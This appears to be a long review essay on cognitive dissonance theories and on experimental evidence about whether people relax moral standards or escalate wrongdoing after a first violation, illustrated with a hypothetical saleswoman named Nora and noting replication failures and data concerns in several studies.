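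Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, was responsible for much of this shift. In his self-consistency account, an act causes dissonance only if it conflicts with what people think of themselves. Dickerson and colleagues (1992) explain in *Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation* that most people think they are good, moral and competent, so they feel dissonance when they choose to do something that contradicts this view. People who already think they are dishonest should therefore feel little dissonance about telling a lie.

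Aronson's group also created dissonance in people who had said only what they believed. In experiments on AIDS prevention in the early 1990s, participants gave speeches in favour of always using condoms and then recalled times when they hadn't used one. Afterwards, they were more determined to use condoms, perhaps because they had just defended that standard in front of others and would have found it hard to reject.

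Claude Steele thought that people mainly need to feel they are good and capable overall, and can tolerate a particular inconsistency if something else restores that feeling. Steele and Liu (1983), in *Dissonance processes as self-affirmation*, tested this with 76 students. After writing an essay against their own views, some students filled in a questionnaire about a value unrelated to the essay before reporting their attitude. These students changed their attitude unless the value was important to them.

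The questionnaire did nothing to resolve the inconsistency, and Steele and Liu concluded that a need for consistency plays no part in dissonance. They got the same result with another issue, another value and another measure of dissonance reduction. Still, the students in the first experiment had different values, and students with different values may have differed in other ways too. Thinking about something important could also make an essay seem trivial by comparison, which would reduce dissonance under Festinger's theory too.

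Aronson and Steele disagree about how self-esteem affects attitude change. Aronson would expect people with a high opinion of themselves to change their attitudes more, since the act conflicts more sharply with that opinion. Steele would expect them to change less, because they have plenty of other good qualities to think about.

In 1984 Cooper and Russell Fazio argued that dissonance doesn't require inconsistency. In their account, people feel dissonance when they believe they are responsible for an unwanted consequence that they could have foreseen. Changing their attitude makes the consequence seem acceptable. If the dull tasks were actually fun, for instance, the student hasn't misled anyone. When Cooper and Worchel repeated Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment in 1970, the smaller payment produced more attitude change only if the listener had believed the lie. In 1989 Scher and Cooper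 found that people changed their attitudes after causing an unwanted result even when they had argued for what they believed.

The condom speeches are hard to explain on this account, because encouraging safe sex does no obvious harm. Jeff Stone and Cooper replied that participants who remembered having unsafe sex were remembering harm they could have caused. This may be right, but if harm that someone only might have caused counts as a consequence, it is hard to think of a violation without one.

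In 2001 Stone and Cooper also tried to settle the disagreement about self-esteem, by proposing that people judge an act against whichever standard is on their mind at the time. The standard may be social, based on what most people would think of the act, or personal, based on what they expect of themselves. Self-esteem should affect the amount of dissonance only when people use a personal standard. Someone with a low opinion of herself may expect to break promises, but she still knows that other people disapprove of it.

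In *Cognitive dissonance theory after 50 years of development*, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2007) review evidence against the self-consistency, self-affirmation and aversive-consequences accounts. They return to Festinger's view, arguing that inconsistency alone can cause dissonance if there is enough of it. They explain this with an action-based model, in which people use their beliefs to decide what to do. Conflicting beliefs therefore pull them towards conflicting actions, and the discomfort pushes them to resolve the conflict so they can act. The model predicts the most attitude change in people who have committed to a course of action and are about to carry it out.

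A common objection to the action-based model is that people who had no choice about acting inconsistently don't seem to need to resolve the conflict. The objection is much weaker since the 2024 replication, in which low-choice students changed their attitudes as much as high-choice students did. That result is harder for Cooper and Fazio to explain, unless the low-choice students also felt responsible.

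### What would happen to Nora's rule

| Explanation | Nora is likely to relax her rule if | She is likely to keep it if |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort (Festinger) | She had little outside reason to sell and can't undo the sale | Her manager insisted on it, or she blames her unease on something else |
| Self-perception (Bem) | She never had strong feelings about promises and sold freely | She knows clearly how she feels about promises, or an order explains the sale |
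| Self-consistency (Aronson) | She thinks of herself as someone who keeps her word | She already thinks she is unreliable, or she restores her good opinion of herself by making amends |
| Self-affirmation (Steele) | The sale makes her doubt that she is a good person, and nothing reassures her | She spends the evening on something she values, such as coaching her daughter's team |
| Aversive consequences (Cooper and Fazio) | The first client loses a contract, as she could have foreseen | He had already found the tiles elsewhere |
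| Personal and social standards (Stone and Cooper) | The sale falls short of the standard she has in mind | She is thinking of a standard that the sale meets, such as a trade custom of holding nothing without a deposit |
| Action-based model (Harmon-Jones) | She has to keep selling in the same way, and her doubts make it harder | She has moved to another job and no longer makes such decisions |

If the client had already found his tiles elsewhere, Nora would still have broken her word, so Festinger would expect some dissonance, but Cooper and Fazio would expect none. Steele would expect an evening's coaching to help, even though it doesn't make the sale any more consistent with her rule. Steele and Liu (1981), in *Making the Dissonant Act Unreflective of Self*, predicted that merely expecting to perform an act that supports the neglected value would prevent attitude change. If so, Nora might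 keep her rule because she intends to honour her next promise, whether or not she does.

### Which explanations need discomfort?

Neither Bem's theory nor self-persuasion requires discomfort. Bem's theory requires an agent that has some record of what it did and under what circumstances, and that infers its own attitudes from that record. The agent's other evidence about its attitudes also has to be weak, or the record won't make much difference. Self-persuasion requires the agent to come up with arguments.

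The other six depend on an unpleasant state. The pill experiments suggest that people have to notice the feeling, since they can attribute it to the wrong cause, and Losch and Cacioppo's results suggest that it has to feel bad. An agent that felt nothing might still be built to remove inconsistencies from its beliefs, and its attitudes might then shift much as Festinger predicted. But the evidence from the pill experiments wouldn't apply to it, because it would have no discomfort to attribute to a pill.

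Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both usually give memory and attention an important role, as Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) point out in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction*. They propose that the attitude change can instead be fairly automatic and need no explicit memory of the behaviour. If they are right, a person who has forgotten breaking a promise could still end up less committed to keeping promises, and self-perception need not involve deliberately reviewing one's past.

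A language model has its earlier outputs in its context window, so it could meet Bem's first condition whether or not it feels anything. It would still have to treat those outputs as evidence of its own attitudes, and their presence in the context window doesn't guarantee that it will.

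## Do people relax a moral standard after breaking it?

Psychologists have rarely measured a person's moral standard both before and after the person broke it. The classic attempt is *Changes in moral attitudes following temptation* (Mills, 1958). Mills first asked sixth-grade pupils what they thought of cheating. They later competed for prizes in a contest where cheating would help them and seemed possible to do unseen. Mills varied the size of the prize and the risk of getting caught, and secretly checked who had cheated. The next day he asked for their views again. In general, the pupils who had cheated had become more lenient towards cheating, and those who had resisted had become stricter.

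Dissonance theory predicts that people will relax a moral standard after breaking it and become stricter after resisting the temptation to break it. A pupil who cheats can feel better by caring less about the rule, and a pupil who resists can justify giving up the prize by deciding that cheating is worse than she used to think.

Festinger's ratio shows how two pupils who start with the same attitude toward cheating could end up with different ones. For illustration, suppose both give the rule against cheating a weight of 6 and the prize a weight of 4.

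| | Dissonance just after the contest | Change in the rule's weight | Dissonance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil who cheats | 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60 | Falls from 6 to 4 | 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50 |
| Pupil who resists | 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40 | Rises from 6 to 8 | 4 / (4 + 8) = 0.33 |

A bigger prize, with a weight of 8, should give the pupil who cheats a better excuse, so her dissonance starts at only 0.43. The pupil who resists gives up more, so her dissonance starts at 0.57. The theory therefore predicts the most leniency from pupils who cheated for a small prize and the most strictness from pupils who turned down a large one.

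### Who chose to cheat?

Mills controlled which prize each pupil saw but not who cheated, so the pupils who cheated may already have differed from the others. In *Academic Dishonesty and Cognitive Dissonance*, Vinski cites a 2001 finding by Jordan that students who cheat view cheating more favourably. We would expect this whether the attitude or the cheating came first.

Mills's study had an advantage over studies of that kind, because he had asked the pupils beforehand and could measure how far each one's view moved. But this doesn't completely solve the problem, because a questionnaire is as rough a measure as the rankings in the older free-choice studies. Suppose two pupils both score 7 out of 10 for strictness. The first pupil's real view is closer to 6, but they happened to answer strictly that day. The second pupil's is closer to 8. The first is more likely to cheat. If only the first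 does, and both answer the second questionnaire accurately, the cheat's score will fall by a point and the other pupil's will rise by a point, although neither has changed their mind.

Varying the prize doesn't solve this problem. Pupils who cheat even for a small prize probably had the most lenient views to begin with, whatever they scored on the first questionnaire, so their scores should fall furthest on the second. Pupils who resist even a large prize probably had the strictest views, so their scores should rise furthest. Dissonance theory predicts the same differences.

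Comparing all the pupils offered a large prize with all those offered a small one, including cheats and resisters, would avoid the bias that arises because pupils chose whether to cheat. But according to the theory, the attitudes of cheats and resisters should change in opposite directions, so a real effect could cancel out in the average.

The honest pupils may also have become stricter for a simpler reason. They were competing for prizes, and they had good reason to be annoyed if they suspected that a classmate had won by cheating.

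Aronson and Carlsmith's toy experiment avoids the selection problem for people who resist, because all the threatened children left the toy alone and so didn't sort themselves into cheats and resisters. Festinger describes a third group, for whom the experimenter took the toy out of the room. Most of these children liked it more afterwards, so being unable to have a toy seems to make it more attractive, and the mild threat was enough to reverse this. But the experiment measured changes in how much the children liked the toy, not whether they had come to think that disobeying was worse.

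### Leniency and forgetting after cheating

*Dishonest deed, clear conscience* (Shu, Gino and Bazerman, 2011) would be close to ideal evidence if its data were sound. It reported four studies, two with imagined situations and two with real opportunities to cheat. They measured moral disengagement, the reasoning people use to make a wrong act seem acceptable. The paper reported that people's own dishonesty increased their moral disengagement and made them forget moral rules, while thinking about someone else's dishonesty did neither. Honest behaviour was associated with stricter views and a better memory for the rules. Mills had reported the same pattern, except for the forgetting.

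The paper can't support any conclusion now. Other researchers have alleged that someone falsified data in several of Francesca Gino's papers. She denies doing so. Her co-author Max Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. His statement is published by Many Co-Authors, a project that reports what Gino's co-authors know about the data in their joint papers. He later cooperated in a direct replication of the second study, which did not confirm the original result. In May 2025 he wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. The journal has published an *Expression of Concern* about the paper.

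In *Sweeping dishonesty under the rug* (2012), Shu and Gino also argued that people forget moral rules after acting unethically. The paper's reliability is uncertain because neither author has answered the Many Co-Authors project's questions about who collected the data and whether anyone else has seen them.

In 2016, Maryam Kouchaki and Gino went further and proposed that people develop "unethical amnesia", in which memories of their own misdeeds become less clear and vivid than other memories. Their paper contained nine studies. Kouchaki told Many Co-Authors that Gino was involved in collecting the data for three of them, and that she herself never had the raw data for those three. The other six don't have that problem. However, FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to reproduce the paper's main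 finding, both of which failed.

The first attempt, published in 2018, concerned the only one of the nine studies that tested the accuracy of people's memories. The others asked how clear or vivid the memories felt. In that study, participants read a story about a chemistry exam and imagined being the main character, who either cheated or resisted the temptation. A week later, they judged 18 statements about details that both versions shared. The 2018 team repeated this twice with much larger groups, then a third time with a new story about a driver who hits a parked car and either leaves a note or drives off.

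| Study | Participants | Correct answers, honest story | Correct answers, dishonest story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 15.23 | 14.37 |
| First repeat | 228 | 12.52 | 13.15 |
| Second repeat | 232 | 13.24 | 13.15 |
| New story | 228 | 12.68 | 13.11 |

The original difference was less than one statement and was barely statistically significant (p = .049). None of the three later differences was significant, and two went in the opposite direction. There was still no significant difference even among participants who found the story easy to imagine and thought the act was wrong. However, all these participants had only imagined doing wrong, and people may be better at forgetting things they really did.

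The second attempt to replicate Kouchaki and Gino's result was part of a larger project. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated one central result from each of 26 online experiments, with an average of 3.5 times as many people as the original studies. Fourteen results replicated. Kouchaki and Gino's was one of the 12 that did not, and the average effect among those 12 was about 3% of its original size.

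Better evidence on forgetting comes from *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives* (Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval, 2020), an experiment in which people could cheat for money. Participants played 20 rounds of a game online. In each round, they saw a wheel with six empty squares and silently chose one. The numbers 1 to 6 then appeared in the squares, and participants reported the number in their square. Higher numbers paid more, and nobody could check which square they had chosen. The researchers could still identify likely cheats, because an honest player's numbers should average about 3.5 and cover the range fairly evenly. About 27% of the players were dishonest by this test.

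Three weeks later, the researchers paid participants to recall accurately how often they had reported each number. Before trying to remember, some participants learned that they could later give up part of their earnings, and that they should do so if they had exaggerated their numbers. The others learned that they wouldn't have this option. Galeotti and colleagues subtracted the average number people recalled from the average they had reported, leaving out the 55 people who had claimed a 6 every time.

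Dishonest players who had no decision to make recalled their numbers as 0.29 too low. So did a control group who couldn't cheat but had similarly lopsided numbers, which are harder to remember, so the error wasn't evidence of a flattering memory. Dishonest players who were about to decide whether to give money back recalled their numbers as 0.54 too low. A second experiment, in which 1,005 people tried to remember on the same day, confirmed that wanting to feel honest wasn't enough by itself to distort their memories.

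The players chose whether to cheat, but the researchers chose which of them would face the later decision, so the comparison between 0.29 and 0.54 is much more reliable than Mills's comparison of cheats and resisters. It is less clear that the extra error was forgetting. Some players may have remembered correctly but given a lower figure because they were about to keep the money. They would have lost some of the payment for accuracy, but people who had already lied for money might accept that. In either case, they changed their account of what they had done, so they did not need to think that lying was acceptable.

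Even if people did forget moral rules after cheating, it might not matter much. If people cheat partly because a rule has slipped their mind, reminding them of it should make them cheat less. An influential 2008 experiment reported that people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) combined 19 replications with 4,674 participants. Among people who had an opportunity to cheat, those given the moral reminder claimed to have solved 0.11 more problems than those given a neutral one (95% interval −0.09 to 0.31). This difference is close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. A reminder may have little effect because most people who cheat on a test presumably already know that it is against the rules.

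### Thinking less of the victim

Someone who has hurt another person can keep the rule against hurting people and decide that the victim deserved it or didn't matter much. Keith Davis and Edward Jones tested this in 1960. Each participant watched an interview with another student and then read him a harsh assessment of his personality that the researchers had written. Only some participants had a choice about doing this. Some also expected to meet the student afterwards and explain that they hadn't meant it.

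Participants lowered their opinion of the student most when they had chosen to read the assessment and didn't expect a chance to take it back. This fits Festinger's view that people change their opinion when they can no longer undo the act. However, the result depends partly on the effect of choice, which did not appear in the 39-laboratory replication, which used essays.

In 1964 David Glass gave participants flattering or unflattering false results from a personality test, then had them give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. Those who received flattering results and had a choice about giving the shocks liked the victim less afterwards. Because Glass decided who received which results, he could separate the effect of self-esteem from other differences between people. His result supports Aronson over Steele in their disagreement about self-esteem.

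Neither experiment shows that the rule stayed as strong as before. Davis and Jones asked participants what they thought of the victim, and so did Glass. If participants had also decided that insulting or shocking people was less serious than they had thought, ratings of the victim would not have revealed it.

Many people enjoy meat but dislike the idea of harming animals. In 2010 Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian had participants eat either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obligation to show moral concern for animals in general, and judged a cow to have lower moral status. Eating beef lowered ratings of the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly. The researchers decided who ate beef, so these differences can't simply reflect the views of people who choose to eat it.

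In 2012, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues reported that people attributed less mental capacity to animals they thought of as food. People also did so when they were expecting to eat meat soon. This timing fits the action-based model, since they were about to act.

Still, most of these participants had eaten meat many times before, so it would be a little surprising if one snack had much lasting effect. They also may not have broken a standard of their own, since a person who already thinks that farming animals is fine and that cows are not very intelligent has nothing to rationalise.

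### Four ways to excuse a broken promise

Researchers often use "rationalisation" or "moral disengagement" for several changes in thinking that affect a moral rule in different ways. For example, Nora sold a pallet of tiles she had promised to hold for a client. She could then reach any of the conclusions below.

| Change | What Nora might conclude | How she would judge a colleague who broke a promise |
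|---|---|---|
| The rule becomes weaker | Promises to clients don't matter much | More gently than before, whatever the promise |
| The rule gains an exception | A promise doesn't count if someone offers more money | More gently only if someone had offered more money |
| She redescribes the act | She only told him that she would try to hold it | As harshly as before |
| She devalues the victim | He wastes everyone's time and would never have turned up | As harshly as before, unless the client was someone she also looked down on |

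Questions about a colleague therefore distinguish these changes better than questions about Nora's own sale, which she might call "not so bad" in all four cases. Because Mills asked about cheating, his study comes closer than the others to measuring the rule. But a pupil who became more lenient may have been thinking mainly of contests, and might have judged cheating on a school exam as strictly as before.

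There isn't good evidence that people generally relax a moral standard after breaking it. Mills's result fits that idea, but it could also come from how pupils sorted themselves into those who cheated and those who didn't. Shu, Gino and Bazerman's paper can't supply the missing evidence. Because hardly anyone has tested the effect properly, I would take the lack of good evidence as a reason to be unsure how large any effect is, not as proof that it never happens.

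The evidence that people make exceptions to a standard is no better. The simplest exception is one that people make for themselves, which a well-known 2007 experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno seemed to show. Participants who gave themselves an easy task and left a tedious one to someone else rated this as fairer than observers rated the same act by another person. A preregistered replication from 2024, listed in FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, did not reproduce the original findings.

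The evidence that people reinterpret their actions or think less of those they harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they relax the standard, because researchers controlled the condition that mattered in those experiments. Galeotti and colleagues found that people who cheated gave a more innocent account of their actions when they were about to need an excuse. The experiments on insults, shocks and dried beef suggest that people may think less of those they harm, but these experiments need large modern replications.

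A weaker rule would plausibly have the widest effect on later behavior. If Nora cares less about promises to clients, she has less reason to keep the next one, whoever the client is and whatever she stands to gain. An exception affects only the cases that fit it, but most cases may fit. Nora is seldom tempted to break a promise unless someone has offered her more money, so an exception for better offers would allow most of the breaches that tempt her.

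Redescribing the act should carry over less well to later acts. Nora can tell herself that she only said she would try, but that excuse won't help if she gives the next client a written guarantee. She could reuse it after another vague promise, though, and she might start making her promises vague for that reason.

A low opinion of the victim affects how someone treats other people only if it extends to them. If Nora decides that this client is a time-waster, the next client is no worse off. But if she decides that small builders in general are time-wasters, she can break her word to any of them and still be sincerely angry when a supplier breaks his word to her.

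## Does one violation make the next more likely?

People who have broken a rule once are more likely than others to break it again, but that would be true even if the first violation had no effect on them. Suppose a fifth of salespeople lie to 80% of their clients, the rest lie to 10%, and these rates never change. A salesperson who has just lied has a 57% chance of lying to the next client, compared with 14% for one who has just told the truth, because the one who lied is more likely to be a frequent liar.

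To find out whether one violation causes another, researchers have to control the first one, or at least the temptation to commit it. The best-known experiments of this kind began with harmless favours.

### From a small favour to a large one

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a man call housewives in Palo Alto, California, and ask eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house and listing every household product. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed to the visit, compared with 22% of the 36 women he had not called before. Among women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked them, 33% agreed to the visit.

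In the second experiment, a visitor asked people either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a huge, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in the front yard. Only 17% of people who hadn't been visited earlier agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display a small safe-driving sign and just under half of those in the other three visited groups. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

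Freedman and Fraser didn't measure attitudes, but a better opinion of road safety can't be the whole explanation, because the petition about California's beauty also made people much more willing to have the sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agreed to the first request came to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. This resembles Bem's self-perception theory. Gamian-Wilk argues in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique* that changes in self-image may lead people to agree to the larger request. But when Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured self-image in 1995, they found that a small request could make people think of themselves as more helpful without making them more likely to help again.

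The effect is also smaller than the original figures suggest. No later study has obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication that produced the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

The people in Palo Alto hadn't broken a rule of their own. If Nora does a client a small favour and then a bigger one, she may have become more obliging. Her first lie could likewise lead to a second without changing what she thinks of lying.

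### Killing insects

To study an act that people find hard to justify and can't undo, Andy Martens and colleagues asked participants in 2007 to play an exterminator and drop live insects into a modified coffee grinder. The insects actually slid into a hidden container and survived, as Littman and Paluck explain in *The Cycle of Violence*. The researchers first told each participant how many insects to kill as "practice", then let them kill at their own pace for a fixed time.

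*Does it Bug You?* (Blatter, 2017) reports that participants who had to kill more insects in a practice round went on to kill more by choice, but only if they saw some similarity between themselves and insects. The researchers had expected this because they thought killing something a bit like yourself is more disturbing and needs more justification. They controlled the number of practice killings but not how similar people felt to insects, so people who felt similar may have differed from the rest in other ways.

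Participants who start by putting five insects into a grinder, instead of one, might later kill more because they have had more practice using it. To test this, Martens, Spee Kosloff and Lydia Eckstein Jackson told some participants in 2010 that the killing was simulated. *Crossing the Line* (Lewis, 2010) reproduces their summary of the results. Starting with five insects instead of one led to more killing later only when participants thought the insects were really dying. Among those who started with five, participants who believed they were killing insects later killed more than those who knew they weren't.

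The second comparison tests whether people speed up only because they lose their initial reluctance. If so, participants who thought they were killing insects should eventually work about as fast as those who knew the insects were safe. In the 2010 study, the first group worked faster, so they seem to have had an additional motive to continue. Martens and colleagues think the motive is dissonance reduction, since stopping would amount to admitting that the first killings were wrong.

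A later experiment supports this less clearly. Jarrett (2012) reports in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)* that Martens and Kosloff gave 50 students two 12-second rounds and let them choose how many woodlice to put in the grinder in each.

| What students believed | Average in first round | Average in second round |
|---|---|---|
| The woodlice were dying | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| It was a simulation | About 5.5 | About 5.5 |

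Martens and Kosloff take the rise from 4.6 to 5.4 as evidence that killing escalates. But the students who thought they were killing only reached the level of the others, so the rise may reflect reluctance that faded after the first round. The small study also had no group that killed nothing in the first round, so it can't separate the effect of having killed from the effect of having had time to get used to the idea.

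None of these results shows that participants came to think killing was more acceptable. In the 2007 experiments, the researchers measured feelings and found that among people who had killed a lot at first, those who killed more afterwards felt better. They inferred the justification from this. Even if they were right, someone can keep killing to avoid admitting a mistake while still believing that killing for no good reason is wrong.

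In *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, Webber (2014) varied how human insects seemed to participants and measured how far people justified killing them. When the insects seemed less human, people were more willing to volunteer to kill them, killed more of them and felt less guilty. These effects were associated with a stronger belief that the killing was morally justified. Because Webber chose how each participant would see the insects, this is fairly good evidence that a lower opinion of the victim can make harm easier. But he produced that opinion before the killing, so the experiments don't show that killing leads people to form it.

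### Cheating a little more each time

Experiments on cheating are closer to Nora's situation. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues gave people problems to solve over three rounds and let them cheat for money. One group's reward for cheating rose gradually from 25 cents per problem to $2.50, while another group's jumped to $2.50 in the last round. About 60% of the first group cheated for the largest reward, compared with about 30% of the second.

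Welsh and colleagues also found that people who faced gradually rising temptations reported more moral disengagement, which statistically accounted for much of their extra cheating. Encouraging people to be vigilant about mistakes and obligations weakened the whole pattern. Of the main escalation studies, this one best measures something like a change in moral thinking.

However, the researchers assigned only the temptations, and people chose whether to cheat. Some people in the gradual group stayed honest in the first round, and those who cheated were presumably less scrupulous to begin with. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the comparison shows the effect of a gradual build-up, not of an earlier violation alone. Being offered a small reward might make cheating seem a normal part of the game even to someone who hadn't yet cheated. The link with moral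 disengagement also has the weakness that Mulder and van Dijk pointed out in earlier research on excuses.

In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues tested whether people become more dishonest with repetition. Each of 80 participants saw a clear picture of a jar of pennies and advised a partner, who had a worse view, on how much money was in it. In some rounds participants earned more if the partner's guess was too high, and their advice became more exaggerated as these rounds went on. This didn't happen when lying would help only the partner, so people weren't just getting careless with their estimates.

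Twenty-five of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less and less to self-serving lies. The bigger the drop from one lie to the next, the more the person's dishonesty tended to grow on the following occasion. This suggests lying had become less upsetting, although the amygdala responds to many things besides unpleasant feelings.

Garrett and colleagues didn't ask whether participants had come to think lying was less wrong, and their results don't require that they had. After enough lies about deliveries, Nora could lose the knot in her stomach that used to warn her but keep the same rule about lying. If a researcher asked her whether lying to clients is acceptable, she would give the same answer as before.

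### When people make up for what they did

Other experiments suggest that doing wrong can make people behave better afterwards. In one that J. Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross published in 1969, participants pressed a switch whenever another man gave a wrong answer. Some thought the switch gave him an electric shock, while for others it only sounded a buzzer. The man then asked them to make telephone calls for a campaign to save redwood trees. About 75% of those who thought they had shocked him agreed, compared with 25% of the others.

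In a second experiment, participants who had given shocks also helped someone other than the victim, while people who had only watched were less willing to help. Pity for the victim therefore can't easily explain the result. Carlsmith and Gross attributed it to guilt, but they didn't measure whether participants' standards had changed. They also asked participants only for a good deed and never gave them a second chance to shock someone.

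A common weakness in the evidence against escalation is that a good deed after a violation doesn't rule out another violation. Nora might feel so bad about lying to one client that she gives money to a food bank, and then lie to another client that afternoon. The donation could even make the second lie easier if it restores her good opinion of herself.

Helping after doing harm is an example of moral cleansing. The reverse is moral licensing, in which people behave worse after a good deed because they feel they have earned some latitude. Together, the two would keep a person's conduct near its usual level. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues had people write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then asked how much they would give to charity. The average offer was $1.07 after flattering words, $2.71 after neutral words and $5.30 after unflattering words.

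These averages came from a small study, and in 2014 Irene Blanken and colleagues published three larger studies that failed to replicate the effects. In a well-known 2006 experiment on a literal version of moral cleansing, people who recalled their own unethical acts reportedly became keener on soap and other cleaning products, but Brian Earp and colleagues failed to reproduce a closely related result in three countries.

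The strength of the evidence for moral licensing depends a lot on how one accounts for unpublished studies. Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies in 2015 and found an average effect of d = 0.31, somewhat below the typical effect in social psychology. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed this evidence using two corrections for publication bias. One reduced the effect to about 0.18 and the other to roughly zero. A more recent meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, covering more than a hundred experiments, found a much larger effect when someone was watching the participants. That would make sense if people use good deeds mainly to protect their reputation, but it is less helpful for predicting what they do alone.

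Even if the licensing effect were solid, we could infer little from it about Nora, because she starts with a bad deed. There is also some evidence that people who harm others are left with lasting distress. Littman and Paluck cite studies of American veterans in which those who had killed were more likely to have post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers allowed for how much combat they had seen. Veterans who killed may have had worse experiences that a measure of combat doesn't capture. Still, we wouldn't expect this result if people routinely justified killing to themselves afterwards.

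### Using dissonance to restore a standard

Dissonance theory allows for people to respond to a violation by keeping the rule and changing their behaviour. Aronson's group used this in its experiments with speeches about condom use, a procedure researchers call hypocrisy induction. The first study, which Aronson, Carrie Fried and Jeff Stone published in 1991, mainly measured what people said they would do. In 1994 Stone and colleagues gave 72 students a chance to buy cheap condoms in private as they left. About 83% of those who had both given the speech and recalled their own lapses bought some, compared with a third to a half of those who had done only one of these things or had only received information.

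Dickerson and colleagues tried the same approach on swimmers at a university pool during a California water shortage. The hypocrisy group signed a poster urging people to take shorter showers and also answered questions about their own water use. They then showered for about 220 seconds on average, compared with about 300 for swimmers nobody had approached. Swimmers who did only one of the two tasks averaged about 250 seconds, a small enough difference from the hypocrisy group that it is uncertain whether combining the tasks had an extra effect.

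A meta-analysis of about 30 years of hypocrisy-induction studies, by Daniel Priolo and colleagues (2019), concluded that the procedure changes both intentions and behaviour. Many of the studies were small, so the true effect could well be weaker than the reported average.

In these experiments, people found the rule hard to disown and had an easy way to follow it. Suppose Nora spends the morning teaching new staff never to promise a delivery date they can't meet, and one of them asks whether she has ever done it herself. She will probably be more careful that afternoon. If nobody raises the subject and her next client is impatient, lowering the standard takes less effort than keeping it.

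People also seem to prefer a remedy that fits the violation. In 1997 Stone and colleagues put students through the condom procedure and then let some of them either buy condoms or give to a homeless charity. Most bought condoms, but when donating was the only option, most gave money. A person who can't easily correct the behaviour may do another good deed instead and continue the behaviour.

### What people think their discomfort means

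Discomfort after a violation can push people to relax the rule, but discomfort at the thought of a violation can stop them from committing it. *The role of emotion in moral socialization* (Dienstbier, 1984) describes an experiment that gave people something else to blame for the feeling. First-year students took a harmless pill, supposedly to test its effect on their vision. Some expected it to cause signs of nervousness, such as a racing heart and trembling hands, while others expected side effects unrelated to nervousness.

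The students then did badly on a vocabulary test that was harder than it looked. They believed that a "board of psychologists" wanted to interview people with especially poor vocabularies. The experimenter showed them the correct answers, told them to tidy up their marks but not to change any answers, and left them with their papers for seven minutes. Pressure-sensitive paper recorded any changes. Among students who could blame the pill for their nervousness, 49% cheated, compared with 27% of the rest (p < .02).

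Nearly all of this difference came from the men. Dienstbier suspected that the threat of an interview had upset the women too much for the pill to matter, and in a follow-up with less threat, it affected women as it had affected men. In another follow-up, men who were told to pay attention to the same bodily signs without taking a pill cheated no more than usual, so people apparently have to attribute the feeling to something irrelevant before it stops restraining them. Dienstbier couldn't completely rule out that the warnings had changed how nervous the students were.

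Zanna and Cooper had used a similar method and found that students who blamed a pill for their tension kept their original attitude. Together, the two results suggest a problem with trying to protect a moral rule by easing the discomfort of breaking it. If Nora blames her unease on a bad night's sleep, she has less reason to relax her rule about honesty, but also less reason to hesitate before the next lie.

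The adults Dienstbier studied were nervous about cheating they hadn't yet done, but his work with children dealt with the time after a violation. In an experiment published in 1975, he and his colleagues asked seven- and eight-year-olds to watch a slow electric car and keep it from leaving its track, with more attractive toys nearby. When the children looked away, the car came off the track. An adult then told some of them that they felt bad because they had done something wrong, and others that it was because someone had found out.

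The adult then left them to watch the car again, this time with apparently no risk of getting caught. The children who thought they felt bad about the act itself kept watch better than those who thought they felt bad about getting caught. The adult had decided which explanation each child heard, so the difference doesn't depend on which children were more conscientious. Dienstbier and colleagues didn't separately measure what the children thought of disobedience, but the result suggests a plausible reason why the same violation could make one person more careful to behave well and lead another to try harder not to get caught.

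### Other reasons to do it again

Littman and Paluck list several processes that might lead from one violent act to another, including desensitisation, moral disengagement and dissonance reduction. They argue that group identification also plays a part, because people who commit violence for a group identify with it more strongly and then become more willing to be violent for it. In an office where everyone lies about delivery dates, Nora's first lie might make her feel more like part of the team, and so more willing to lie again.

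Habituation has the most direct physiological evidence, though much of it comes from violent video games. In studies that Littman and Paluck cite, people who had just played a violent game showed a weaker brain response to violent pictures, and the weaker response predicted more aggression in a later task. But an experiment by Christopher Ferguson and Stephanie Rueda, summarised by Lewis, found no difference in aggression among 103 young adults who played a violent game, a non-violent one or none. Shooting at figures on a screen also breaks few people's moral rules, so even a reliable effect would show only that people can get used to violence.

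These explanations lead to different predictions about Nora after her first lie.

| Reason for a second lie | What has changed | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Lying upsets her less | She still judges a colleague's lie as harshly as before |
| Learning | She thinks clients rarely check | She stops when she learns that the next client does check |
| Stable character | Nothing | She would have told the second lie even without the first |
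| Justifying the first lie | She doesn't want to admit that it was wrong | She is more honest when a truthful answer wouldn't reflect on it |
| A weaker standard | She thinks lying is less serious | She judges lies more gently, including lies by people she has never met |

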